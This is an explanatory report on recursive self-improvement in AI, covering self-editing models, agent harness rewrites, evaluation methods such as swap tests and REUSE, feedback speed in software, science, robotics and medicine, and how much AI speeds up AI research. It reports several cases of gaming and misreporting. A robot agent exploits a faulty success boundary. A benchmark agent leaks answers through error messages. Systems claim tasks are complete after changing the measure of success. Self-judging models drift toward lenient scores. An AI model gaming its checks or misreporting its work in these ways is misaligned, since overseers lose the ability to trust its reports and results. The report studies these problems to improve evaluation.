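The researchers also tested whether the model could diagnose a planted fault. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero, and had the undamaged model repair it. The model found the right matrix and brought accuracy back to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent before the damage. It also changed 19 healthy matrices, and without those changes accuracy would have reached 55.0 percent. Smaller models in the same family did much worse at editing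 themselves. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew its edits, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

This system fits Level 2 of the roadmap, even though its weights change. The model diagnoses a weakness and chooses a fix, but the researchers supply the problems and the procedure, which stays the same from one session to the next. By contrast, *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a setup in which the improver changes in every generation. A model writes a program that edits its weights, and if the edit helps on tasks the model never sees, the edited model writes the next program. This would count as Level 5 only if the edits changed how the model improves itself, not just how well it solves the tasks.

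### Is an agent with a new harness a successor?

Version 85 of Weco's agent is a successor in the broad sense, because it inherits every rewrite that passed the tests. But none of the three harness systems produced a new model, which is what someone will probably imagine when they read that an AI can build its own successors. The two meanings are easy to confuse because, as *Compile Once, Run Cheap* points out, people who work on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that improve something outside a frozen model.

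A new harness can matter as much as a new model. Srikanth and colleagues ran the original agent and version 85 on three different models, with $20 for each attempt. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the new harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the old one. The new harness also worked when the researchers switched models. An edit to one model's weights generally can't be moved to another model. For example, the direction that the 27-billion-weight model found in its eighth layer would be meaningless in a model with different weights.

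On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness gave Claude Fable 5 no clear gain. A stronger model may already do by itself what the harness arranges for a weaker one. If so, some harness improvements will become obsolete when the next model arrives. The fixed model also limits the loop. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote every rewrite in the eight-day run, and it got no better at judging search algorithms during that time, except for what it could read in the results of earlier attempts.

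An AI agent can train new weights without creating its own successor. In *RSI Arena*, ten agents each turned a basic model into a working assistant, but the same ten agents, rather than the assistants, carried out the second stage of training.

The more useful test is therefore whether the new version takes over the work of improvement, whichever part of the system changed. Agents in the DGM and HyperAgents do this in every generation, so they have successors even though their models stay the same. In AIDE², a new version took over only when Weco promoted version 47, and in the experiments of Fan and colleagues a new version never did. None of these systems designed and trained a new model that then designed the next one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues envisaged agents rewriting their own training code and training new models, but left this for later because it would take so much compute.

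## How to test whether a system has become better at improving

A system may score higher after editing itself because it was lucky or learned the quirks of its tests, without having become better at improving. "The last AI built by humans" lists four questions to ask about any claimed gain: can someone measure it independently, does it last, does it transfer to other tasks, and can people undo it?

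A measurement is independent if the system had no influence over the tasks or the grading. This is hard to arrange. The robot that spent 123 rounds developing skills without succeeding at its target task had to pass several tests before it could keep a change, including trials on fresh scenes. But Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng recount in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that the program judging whether it had reached its target used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface. One of the "laws" in *MetaRSI / RSI2* is that a score is meaningful only if the loop cannot rewrite the check that produces it. That isn't enough, because an agent can exploit a faulty check without editing it, as this one did.

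A gain also has to outlast the task that produced it, so *Who Improves the Robot?* does not count a robot's change of plan within one episode as improvement. Later changes can undo a gain. DataFoundry, a system that evolves programs for preparing data, performed best after two rounds, and one more round cut its score on finance from 66.1 to 58.3.

Improvements often carry over only partly to new tasks. A coding system called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, a gain of 42.4 points, on the 60 tasks that guided its changes. On two other benchmarks, the resulting harness gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points.

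Whether people can undo a change depends on what they saved and what happened afterward. The calendar company can delete a note in seconds. It will have more trouble undoing a faulty time-zone tool if the agent has since used it to write training data for a new model. The Rundown AI argues that laboratories need to be clear about which changes a system can make, who checks them and who can block a release. To test a new improver against an old one, a company must also have kept the old one and a copy of the system they both started from.

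A gain can pass all four tests even if the system has not become better at improving, because the routine that produced the gain may be no better than before.

### Five claims that need different evidence

Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that people often treat as one when they say a system improves itself. The first is about the system the loop produces, and the other four are about the loop itself.

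| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final version beats the first on held-out tasks, with an equal budget and a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one used in development | A higher score on the tasks that guided the changes |
| Accumulation | An independent score for each version the loop kept, on one fixed set of tasks | A single test at the end |
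| Repeatability | Two or more complete runs from the same start, with an independent test of each result | Several tests of the one system that a single run produced |
| Better improver | A swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver work on the same starting system with the same budget | A better product, or the ability to edit the improver |
| Compounding | Repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage grows, with the total cost | A few good rounds in a row |

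*Held-out* tasks are ones that nobody used to decide which changes to keep, which settings to use or which version to report. If a company tests ten versions on a held-out benchmark and publishes the best score, it has used the benchmark to choose which version to report, so the tasks are no longer held out.

A study needs evidence only for the claims it makes. The first three claims can be true even if the improver never changes, and many useful systems have a fixed improver. A later claim also doesn't always depend on the earlier ones. For example, every run of a loop might end with a better system even though the score dropped in some rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the September survey by Hao Wu, Qingsong Wen and colleagues, makes similar distinctions between gains on tasks, capabilities that a system retains, and better procedures for updating it.

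### Scores that rise when nothing improves

Suppose the calendar agent proposes 99 changes to itself, none of which makes any difference. Each version's score on the test bugs still varies a little by chance, and the agent keeps any version that beats the best score so far. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on up to 1 in 100 for the last. The agent will therefore keep, on average,

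1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

useless changes. This is the first of three propositions that Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove. They also calculate how much the score will appear to rise. The highest of 100 random scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard deviation is three points, the agent will seem to have gained about 7.5 points. On an independent test, the average gain would be zero.

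The most productive run of AIDE² also made 99 proposals and kept seven. The number kept is weak evidence of progress on its own, and the results on separate benchmarks are much better. The calculation is only a reference point for real systems, because it assumes that chance affects each version's score independently. Versions that attempt the same bugs tend to be lucky or unlucky together, which reduces the effect. A developer can measure the effect with a *null control*, which runs the same loop with shuffled feedback to see how far the score rises without useful feedback.

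New tasks don't help if the grader is biased in the same way as before. Suppose the calendar company has a model grade how clearly the agent explains its repairs, and this model scores long explanations too highly. The agent learns to write longer ones, which inflates its score by ten points. If the company then tests the agent on new bugs with a second model that has half the bias, the result will still overstate the gain by five points. In general, the second test's error is *λ* times the growth in the first grader's bias, where *λ* is the fraction of that bias the second grader shares.

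This second proposition matters more because a grader from another company is not always independent. In a study by Chenyu Zhou, a model learned from its own judgement of its answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share matching a hidden answer key stayed at 20 percent. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. To find out how much bias two graders share, developers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to theirs, such as a program that checks the answer or a panel of experts.

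### The swap test

Both of these problems affect claims about the product. A claim about the improver runs into another one, even when every score is accurate.

Suppose an agent scores 40 on a fair test. Its improver works on it for one round and raises its score to 50. The improver also rewrites itself, and in the second round the new improver raises the agent's score from 50 to 58. The second gain is smaller, but that might only mean that the easy fixes were gone.

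To judge the new improver, someone has to give the old one the same version of the agent, which scored 50, and the same budget. If the old improver raises the score to 60, the new improver is worse, even though the agent got better. If the old improver reaches only 54, the new one is better, even though its gain was smaller than the previous gain.

| Starting system | Result with the old improver | Result with the new improver |
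|---|---|---|
| First version (scores 40) | 50 | not tried |
| Second version (scores 50) | **60, known only from the swap test** | 58 |

An ordinary run fills in only the diagonal of this table, from top left to bottom right, because each version of the system works with its own improver. The third proposition in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* is that repeating such runs cannot fill in the other cells. If each version is tested only with its own improver, the results would look the same whether the change in the improver had helped, hurt or done nothing. To tell the difference, developers have to test versions with improvers from other versions.

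A fair comparison starts both improvers from the same system, because systems with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. An old improver tested on A will therefore look far worse than a new one tested on B, even though the two improvers are equally good. At the calendar company, A might be a bug fixer with fifty unrelated faults, and B might be one that fails every task because it gives its answers in the wrong format.

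*MetaRSI / RSI2* tested this by making two copies of one released system and having the original improver work on one and an updated improver on the other. With the same budget and sealed test data, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. This is evidence that the updated improver is better, but only from one starting point. To show compounding, the researchers would have to update the improver again and find that its advantage kept growing.

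A swap test is difficult when the improver and the product are the same, as in an agent that edits its own code or a model that trains itself. One solution is to have the earlier and later versions both work on a third system. In a test of MASS, a system in which one model serves as agent, evaluator and optimiser, two generations of the model each designed workflows for the same tasks.

Many researchers instead compare a loop that can change its improver with one that keeps it frozen. Zhang and colleagues did this with both the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents. This tests whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run, which may be what a developer most wants to know. But after a few rounds the two loops are working on different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the new improver's skill.

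### What 114 studies tested

To find out how often researchers collect such evidence, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a large preprint archive for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. By 17 October 2026 there were 173, including 106 that had appeared since the start of September. They kept the 114 papers whose researchers ran and tested their own loop, and recorded 30 facts about each. The results below cover the 90 of these in which the researchers called their own system RSI.

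| What the study reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Some test of the product beyond the tasks that guided development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes or versions | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another method on an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Independent tests of two or more complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Independent tests across rounds, among those claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
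| A swap test on an equal budget, among those claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The first two rows differ mostly because some studies also used their test tasks for some selection, or didn't explain how the test and selection tasks were related. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system also changed its own evaluator, and in eight of those the researchers reported no fixed outside reference to constrain the changes.

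The last row is the most important one for RSI. Of the other 22 teams, 19 still made a comparison: three ran the two improvers from the same start but didn't state that the budgets were equal, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made some other comparison. The remaining three made none. In 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, the researchers' own method won. Most teams therefore got the result they wanted, but from an experiment that couldn't separate a better improver from a better starting point.

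The four swap tests aren't equally convincing either. STOP's result depended on the model, and MASS's scores rose when models did the judging but stayed flat on two benchmarks that use executable tests. The other two tests were in MetaRSI and Sivia, a system that learns to draw, whose learned method of updating a skill beat its original one. AIDE² also ran a proper swap test, but it isn't among the 26 because it didn't claim that its improver had got better.

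The other figures need more caution because an AI assistant did the first round of coding, and people never checked most of its entries individually. When a human coder independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, the two disagreed on 177 entries, and a third reader sided with the human on 174 of them. Among the RSI studies in this sample, only 45 percent had tested on tasks not used for selection, and only 14 percent had independently tested two or more runs, so the figures of 60 and 22 percent are probably too high. The count of four is more reliable because an independent coder examined all the comparisons between improvers, but with only 26 studies, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 percent.

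The search also missed work that doesn't use the term. A second set of 20 well-known papers, mostly from outside the search, showed much the same pattern. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP ran a matched swap test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count the transfer experiment in HyperAgents, which is also in this set, because it moved the task agent along with the meta agent. That seems harsh, since Zhang and colleagues also transferred the meta agent alone, and it accounted for nearly the whole gain. The audit also records only what researchers reported, so it shows that most claims of a better improver lack the right test, not that the improvers failed it.

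### Tests that wear out

A held-out test becomes less trustworthy each time a loop uses it to make a decision. If the calendar company uses the same 200 reserved bugs to decide whether to approve each change, the agent can gradually learn which kinds of change score well, even if it never sees the bugs.

A false promotion is a change that wins approval without improving the system. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three causes. First, the candidate with the best score is often the luckiest one. Second, more rounds of testing create more opportunities for a change to pass by luck. Third, later candidates build on earlier results from the same test, so they are no longer independent of it. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of tests, which addresses the first two causes but not the third.

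Their remedy, REUSE, compares each candidate with the current version on the same tasks and counts only the tasks that one passes and the other fails. If the two were equally good, each would win about half of these. REUSE approves the candidate only if its lead would be very unlikely between equally good versions. It then reports to the improver which candidate it approved, if any, but not the scores.

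Withholding the scores makes the third problem manageable. The improver can learn about the test only through the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is finite. REUSE divides a total error budget, *α*, among all of them. In round *t*, after *p* approvals and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

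where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways the earlier approvals could have been spread over the earlier rounds. If *α* is 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every approval in the entire run is a real improvement. This holds however clever the improver is, as long as the test tasks are a fair sample and only the decisions leak out.

The drawback is that approval gets harder. Suppose the calendar agent proposes one change per round, and REUSE uses half of each *δ* for this comparison and the other half to estimate the size of the gain. In the first round, a new version that loses on no bugs needs to win on eight. By round 20, after three approvals, it needs to win on 29. With only 200 bugs, REUSE would reject many real improvements.

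Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a standard problem in which a program predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 30 times for each method and size of test. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether the approved changes really improved the program. Up to 20.7 percent of approvals were false with the methods that current self-improving systems use, while none were false with REUSE.

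The final programs were about equally good, however. On a test of 2,000 examples, keeping the best-scoring candidate improved accuracy by 7.04 points, and REUSE improved it by 7.02. The simple method approved about 13 candidates per run, two or three of them falsely, while REUSE approved about three in total. In this experiment, false approvals did little harm to the final program, but they would have misled anyone who counted all 13 approvals as improvements. Such errors matter when someone claims that improvements are accumulating, or when an improver studies its past successes to decide what to try next.

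A cruder correction, which splits the error budget evenly across all 1,600 possible comparisons, also made no false promotions but gained only 2.35 points, much less than REUSE. REUSE probably does better because it allocates more of its error budget to the early rounds, when big improvements are easiest to find. Sun and colleagues tested it on only one classification problem, so it is unknown whether it works as well for coding agents or model training. An agent that gets no scores from the test also needs other data to learn why its changes failed.

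### When the tests cost too much

The obvious objection is that this kind of testing works for small programs but is unrealistic for large models, because no company will repeat a pretraining run several times just to show that its method is reliable. Even among the 90 RSI studies, most of which involved nothing that large, 73 percent reported a single run or didn't say how many they had done.

This is a good argument against demanding repeated runs of the largest models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng accept it, and suggest that developers who can't rerun a loop should limit their claim to the one run they observed. It is a weaker argument against the other controls, such as keeping some tasks out of development, which costs very little compared with training a model.

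A swap test also adds only one round, run with the old improver, since the round from 50 to 58 in the example above was going to happen anyway. But one round each may not be enough to tell two improvers apart. AIDE²'s developers ran three for each and still couldn't. A company could instead have both improvers write training recipes for a small model, repeat that many times, and then confirm the result with a single pair of larger runs. This takes far less compute than repeating full rounds, but the better recipe for a small model may not be the better one for a large model.

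REUSE can be expensive in a different way, because small gains take many tasks to detect. Suppose the old and new versions get different results on a fifth of the tasks. By the formula Sun and colleagues derive, detecting a two-point gain in round 20, after three approvals, would take about 19,600 tasks. A program that classifies forests in milliseconds could easily run that many. For research agents that spend up to $5 on each task, the test would cost up to $98,000 per candidate. A company testing such agents would have to settle for detecting only large gains or keep buying new test tasks. Sun and colleagues list periodically refreshed tests as future work.

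In the invented example, a company that skipped the swap test and looked only at its product would see the score rise from 40 to 50 to 58 and conclude that its new improver was working. But the old improver would have raised the score two points higher in that round, and the company would keep using the worse one in every later round.

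## Why reliable feedback decides which fields move first

The calendar company can test a new version of its bug fixer in an afternoon. A company that makes surgical robots or heart drugs might need months or years to learn whether a change helped. "The last AI built by humans" uses this difference to predict where self-improving AI will advance first. According to The Rundown AI, the paper presents coding as the clearest route because software tests give immediate feedback, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. By this argument, a field's pace depends on how much time and money each trial takes, how easily people can verify that a change helped, and how freely they let new versions act in the real world.

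*MetaRSI / RSI2* makes a stronger claim and calls it a law: "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." This means self-improvement is possible in any field where results can be checked, and AI's ability in that field only determines whether the effort is worthwhile. Anyone bringing self-improvement to a new field should therefore build a checker first.

Checking changes is already the largest expense in some self-improvement loops. According to 虎嗅网, verification took between 74.8 and 93.6 percent of the cost in a study of the "RSI tax". Even if proposing changes cost nothing, the total would fall by only 6.4 to 25.2 percent. An improver that needed fewer attempts would save much more, because there would be fewer changes to check.

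### One round of improvement in four fields

In software, a round can take only hours. AIDE² got through 99 rewrites of its research agent in eight days, or about one every two hours. If a rewrite fails, the system simply goes back to the previous version. A company can rent more computers to test several rewrites at once, and it can release a change to a few users first. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, according to Huxiu, agents help propose changes, write the code and run A/B tests, which give some users the old version and others the new one. An A/B test takes longer than a test suite because enough people have to use both versions, but it measures something closer to what the company wants.

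Some scientific fields give feedback much faster than others. An AI system called JARVIS completed a whole improvement loop on an electronic filter for 60 hertz, the frequency of mains hum in North America. 虎嗅网 reports that in the first round the filter weakened the signal by 50.6 decibels, to about a 340th of its original voltage. An instrument can measure this in seconds, whereas an agent trying to breed drought-resistant wheat would have to wait for the wheat to grow.

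Many scientific results are also harder to check than a voltage. Chen, Wang and Qu describe agents that reached the right answer in simulated physics while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. A test of the answer alone would have passed them. Models are poor at judging which projects deserve laboratory time. On SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals with quality ratings from human reviewers, the twelve leading models tested were generally too optimistic.

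Feedback is slow in robotics because each attempt happens in the physical world. Suppose a robot takes a minute to put a cup in a cupboard, and resetting the scene takes another. A hundred attempts take more than three hours, and faster computers won't shorten them. The model can be expensive too. In a system called EmbodiedEvo, GPT-6 Astra reasons through every robot task using skills it developed earlier. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* reports that each test attempt costs an average of $5.73 in model fees, so a hundred would cost $573.

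Medicine often has the slowest feedback of the four. Suppose an AI recommends treatments to prevent strokes, and 4 percent of its patients have a stroke within a year. If a new version reduced this to 3 percent, a trial would need about 5,300 patients on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even if they all joined on the first day, the trial would take a year. Doctors also can't test version after version on patients to find out which ones do harm. And if the AI kept adapting during the trial, as it would at Level 4 of the roadmap, the results would no longer apply to any one version.

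Medicine has faster measurements, but they don't directly measure patient outcomes. Blood pressure can respond to treatment within weeks, and researchers have built detectors that find invented statements in AI summaries of clinical records. An AI could improve quickly on either measure without reducing the number of strokes its patients have.

### From proof checkers to a model's own confidence

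Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the evaluators that guide self-improvement by reliability. This table lists the most reliable first.

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a mathematical proof | Few goals can be stated precisely enough |
| Execution feedback | A test suite that runs the agent's code | Wrong code can pass |
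| Learned judge | A second model that grades an essay | It can't reliably grade work beyond its own ability, and the improver can learn its preferences |
| The model's own signals | Its confidence, or how often its answers agree | It can be confidently and consistently wrong |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a loop that proves theorems can run indefinitely without accepting an invalid proof. But the guarantee covers only the statement the checker was given. If the calendar company proved that its tool always applies the offset listed in its table, the proof would be valid even if the table was out of date.

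Chen, Wang and Qu observe that the systems that have shown the most improvement tend to use evaluators from the top of this list. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that discovered new algorithms, use the top two kinds of evaluator. Methods in which a model criticises its own answers lasted mainly where researchers added an outside check, such as running the code.

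The Mirror Loop experiment tested the lowest kind of feedback on the list, a model's criticism of its own work. Researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds, on four kinds of task, with no outside information. The amount of new information in the revisions fell by 55 percent, because the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. After a single verification step in the third round, they made substantial changes again. This is good evidence that some outside check matters, but it doesn't establish the order of the other three kinds of feedback. The experiment also measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved.

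The wider pattern may have another explanation, because coding and mathematics have plenty of training data as well as exact checkers, and gains there are easy to demonstrate. A system that writes essays might improve just as much without anyone being able to prove it. One exception to the pattern is Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model answers questions that come without solutions, checks its own answers and trains on the ones it approves. The model got better at mathematics, science and coding with no outside evaluator. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how far people can trust a loop than to whether it will produce gains.

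### How a loop goes wrong when its evaluator is weak

An improvement loop keeps whatever scores well, so the longer it runs, the more likely it is to find the evaluator's mistakes. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case from the Meta-Agent Challenge, a benchmark, in which an agent had to build a program for a task it couldn't solve honestly. The agent built one whose error messages revealed the answers, then submitted those answers. Nobody had suggested this, and the researchers discovered it only when they read the logs. Stronger models cheated more often and more subtly, so a test that is good enough for one generation of agents may not be for the next.

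An agent that can edit its own test can take the easier option of changing the test instead of completing the task. In Zhang Jing's *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026), Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that AI systems in his work on self-improvement sometimes reported completing a task when they had changed the measure of success. Hidden tests make such cheating harder, but Huxiu notes that they reduced it in AIDE² without ending it.

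Another response is to make the test harder as the agent improves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does this, as Alex Iacob, one of the researchers behind it, explained in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). This would be expensive if every new evaluation needed the best available model. However, when the researchers had an open model share the work with ChatGPT-5.5, the two together reviewed papers almost as well as ChatGPT-5.5 alone. These evaluators are still models, and they can go wrong in ways that a fixed test can't.

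Feedback can become unreliable when a judge becomes more lenient. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, a model graded answers and also graded its own grading, which was supposed to make it a better judge. Huxiu reports that the model gradually came to favour high scores when grading its own grading. Scores can then rise without the answers improving, as happened in Chenyu Zhou's study.

Tan and colleagues, whose work Chen, Wang and Qu discuss, identified one cause of such errors. When a model's reward depends on its own confidence, it gets too much reward for confident mistakes. Suppose the calendar agent is 95 percent sure that New Zealand is always twelve hours ahead, which is false, and 60 percent sure of a true fact about Lord Howe Island. Training will strengthen the false belief more than the true one. The agent then becomes even surer of its mistake, so it gets even more reward for that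 mistake in the next round.

Judge models can still be useful. An early study found that they agreed with people about 80 percent of the time, although they favoured long answers and answers like their own. Gao and colleagues found that when developers optimise a model against a learned judge, the true quality of the model's work first rises and then falls. A judge that is good enough for a short run can therefore make the model worse in a long one, which is a particular problem for a loop meant to keep going.

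The third kind of failure comes from training on generated data. In an experiment published in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. The later models lost the rare parts of the original data, and their output degenerated.

Chance alone can remove rare cases. Suppose one booking in 1,000 involves a half-hour clock change, and each version of the calendar agent learns only from 1,000 bookings that the previous version generated. The chance that a batch contains no such booking is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The next version would then have no example to learn from and be unlikely to generate one, so the case may disappear for good.

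Chen, Wang and Qu note that adding real data can prevent this, but that nobody has established how much is enough. Variety can also shrink in systems like R-Zero, where one model writes problems for another to solve. The first model may end up producing a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, and the second then has little new to learn from.

### Robots that learn from trials that can break things

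It is harder for a robot than for a coding agent to find out what happened. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Hai Zhou, Fan Yang and colleagues point out that a robot gets only partial, noisy observations, while a computer can often record everything that happens in a program. Suppose a robot's camera shows a cup on a shelf but not that the cup is about to fall off. The robot may keep the motion that put the cup there and use that motion to train later versions. If a cup slips because the gripper is worn, the robot may attribute the slip to its plan and rewrite a part that was working.

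Zhou, Yang and colleagues count a lasting change to a robot as physical self-improvement only if no person wrote the change and it depended on what happened when the robot acted, either in the real world or in a physics simulator. The changed robot must also score higher than the original in an independent evaluation.

The process is recursive only if each new improvement procedure also beats the previous one in a swap test and the gain extends to other tasks. Taking a cup from a table and taking it from the top of a cabinet count as the same task, but taking it from inside a closed cabinet is a new task because the robot also has to open the door. By this standard, a robot that learned to plug in a USB connector from various starting positions had improved at only one task. Zhou, Yang and colleagues found no system that had demonstrated physical recursive self-improvement.

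Simulators make trials much cheaper. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, which used only simulation, five of the seven finished skills came from first drafts that cost between $4.29 and $8.22 each. Including the 13 failed campaigns, the cost was $55 per finished skill.

Safety was harder to achieve than success. A skill had to complete at least 95 of 100 trials without a single safety stop. On the hardest task, the skills completed 78 to 95 trials but triggered 3 to 16 safety stops. Giving the model more practice layouts didn't solve the problem.

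Even 100 trials without a safety stop would have left open a true stop rate as high as 3.6 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,700 trials without a stop. At two minutes per trial, one real robot would need more than five days of continuous work, and it might have to start again after the next change to the skill. A simulator could finish much sooner, but it only approximates contact and motion, so people would still need to test the real robot.

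The risk also adds up over many rounds. If the chance of an injury is at most 0.1 percent in each round, the total chance over 50 rounds could be as high as 5 percent. This calculation holds only if the 0.1 percent limit stays valid as the robot changes and its parts wear out. Trials of rejected versions count too, since those versions can hurt someone during testing.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds that robots have to keep their existing abilities while they learn, with limited robot time and human help. Rechecking old skills takes time away from practising new ones. A system called EmbodiedRSI makes better use of robot time by tracking several competing explanations and picking the physical experiment that can best tell them apart. It reached a success rate of 71.3 percent on a real robot.

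### When the tests pass but the software is worse

Software has the fastest feedback of the four fields, but a fast test can be wrong. Suppose the calendar agent raises its score by adding a special case for each of its 200 test bugs. The company learns within minutes that the old bugs are gone, but engineers now have to work around 200 exceptions, and changes that used to take hours take days. The company may not notice for months that the software has become harder to maintain, and security flaws can go unnoticed for even longer.

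A test's approvals also become less trustworthy as good changes get rarer. Suppose a test suite approves every good change and 5 percent of harmful ones. If one proposal in five is good, then out of 100 proposals, it approves 20 good changes and four harmful ones. As the easy improvements run out, which happens sooner in a faster loop, good proposals might fall to one in 50. The suite then approves two good changes and about five harmful ones per 100 proposals. Its error rates haven't changed, but most of the changes it approves now make the software worse.

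People therefore still check much of the code that AI writes. 虎嗅网 reports that AI writes more than 75 percent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) involve little human interaction. Anthropic needs line-by-line checks because, according to Der Spiegel, the machine too often invents something that doesn't work. Where every change needs such review, the reviewers' speed limits the loop more than the tests' speed does.

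The roadmap's order of fields is still a reasonable rough guide, because software has more tasks with quick and accurate feedback than medicine. But tasks within a field can differ as much as the fields do. An agent that makes a program run faster can measure its success in seconds, while one that tries to make the program pleasant to use has to wait for people to try it. In medicine, an AI that outlines tumours on scans can practise against thousands of outlines doctors have already drawn, years before anyone knows whether its work helps patients live longer.

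## Whether AI already speeds up AI research and lowers its cost

AI research also has some tasks with fast feedback and others with slow feedback. An agent can find out within minutes whether a training program runs faster, but a company may need weeks of a data centre's time to learn whether a new architecture was worth trying. The leading laboratories now give agents much of the work with fast feedback and some of the work with slow feedback. The figures they publish measure four different things: the share of code AI writes, the share of research it leads, how fast models improve, and the cost of a given improvement.

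Each of these can change without the others. Suppose the calendar company's agent writes 80 percent of its code. Engineers might still choose every project, so the agent would lead none of them. The bug fixer might improve no faster than before, because each version still has to wait a month for customers' reports. And if running the agent costs more than the engineers' time it saves, each improvement costs more than it used to.

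### Writing 80 percent of the code

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to the company's records. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because the records have gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

This doesn't show how much time the company saves. Suppose a project takes an engineer five days, half of it writing code and half planning, reading results and waiting for runs to finish. If an AI instantly writes 80 percent of the code, the project takes three days, so the engineer works 1.67 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes a quarter of the time the engineer would have needed to write it, the project takes three and a half days, and the speed-up falls to 1.43. Even if the AI instantly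 wrote all the code and none of it needed checking, the speed-up could not exceed 2, because the other half of the work would still take two and a half days.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it because people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

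Engineers can also use the time they save to write more code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tried to convert it into research output in a note of 8 July. One of the formulas it used is a standard one from economics:

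*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is a researcher's total output, *C* is the code, *N* is everything else the researcher does, and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. If *β* is one half and *C* rises eightfold, *Y* rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. All the models in the note gave a gain of more than 2 times. But they assume that new code is as good as old code and takes no more lines to do the same job. If Claude uses twice as many lines, *C* has really risen only fourfold and *Y* only doubles. In a later note, METR (2026) said that code output is difficult to map to research productivity.

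Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job, so the fixes were valuable but did not save four years of anyone's time.

### Who decides what to try next

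By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development but works fully autonomously in none of it. The difference between leading and working fully autonomously depends on who chooses the problem and who steps in when the work goes wrong. OpenAI has published more detail on both.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked.

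The figure of 3.1 measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed repair adds a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still do a lot of steering, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning.

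OpenAI is running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Agents have probably helped, but the company's supply of chips also grew a great deal over the same period, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects. Fewer people now ask colleagues for technical help, which is a smaller piece of evidence that agents are helping. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

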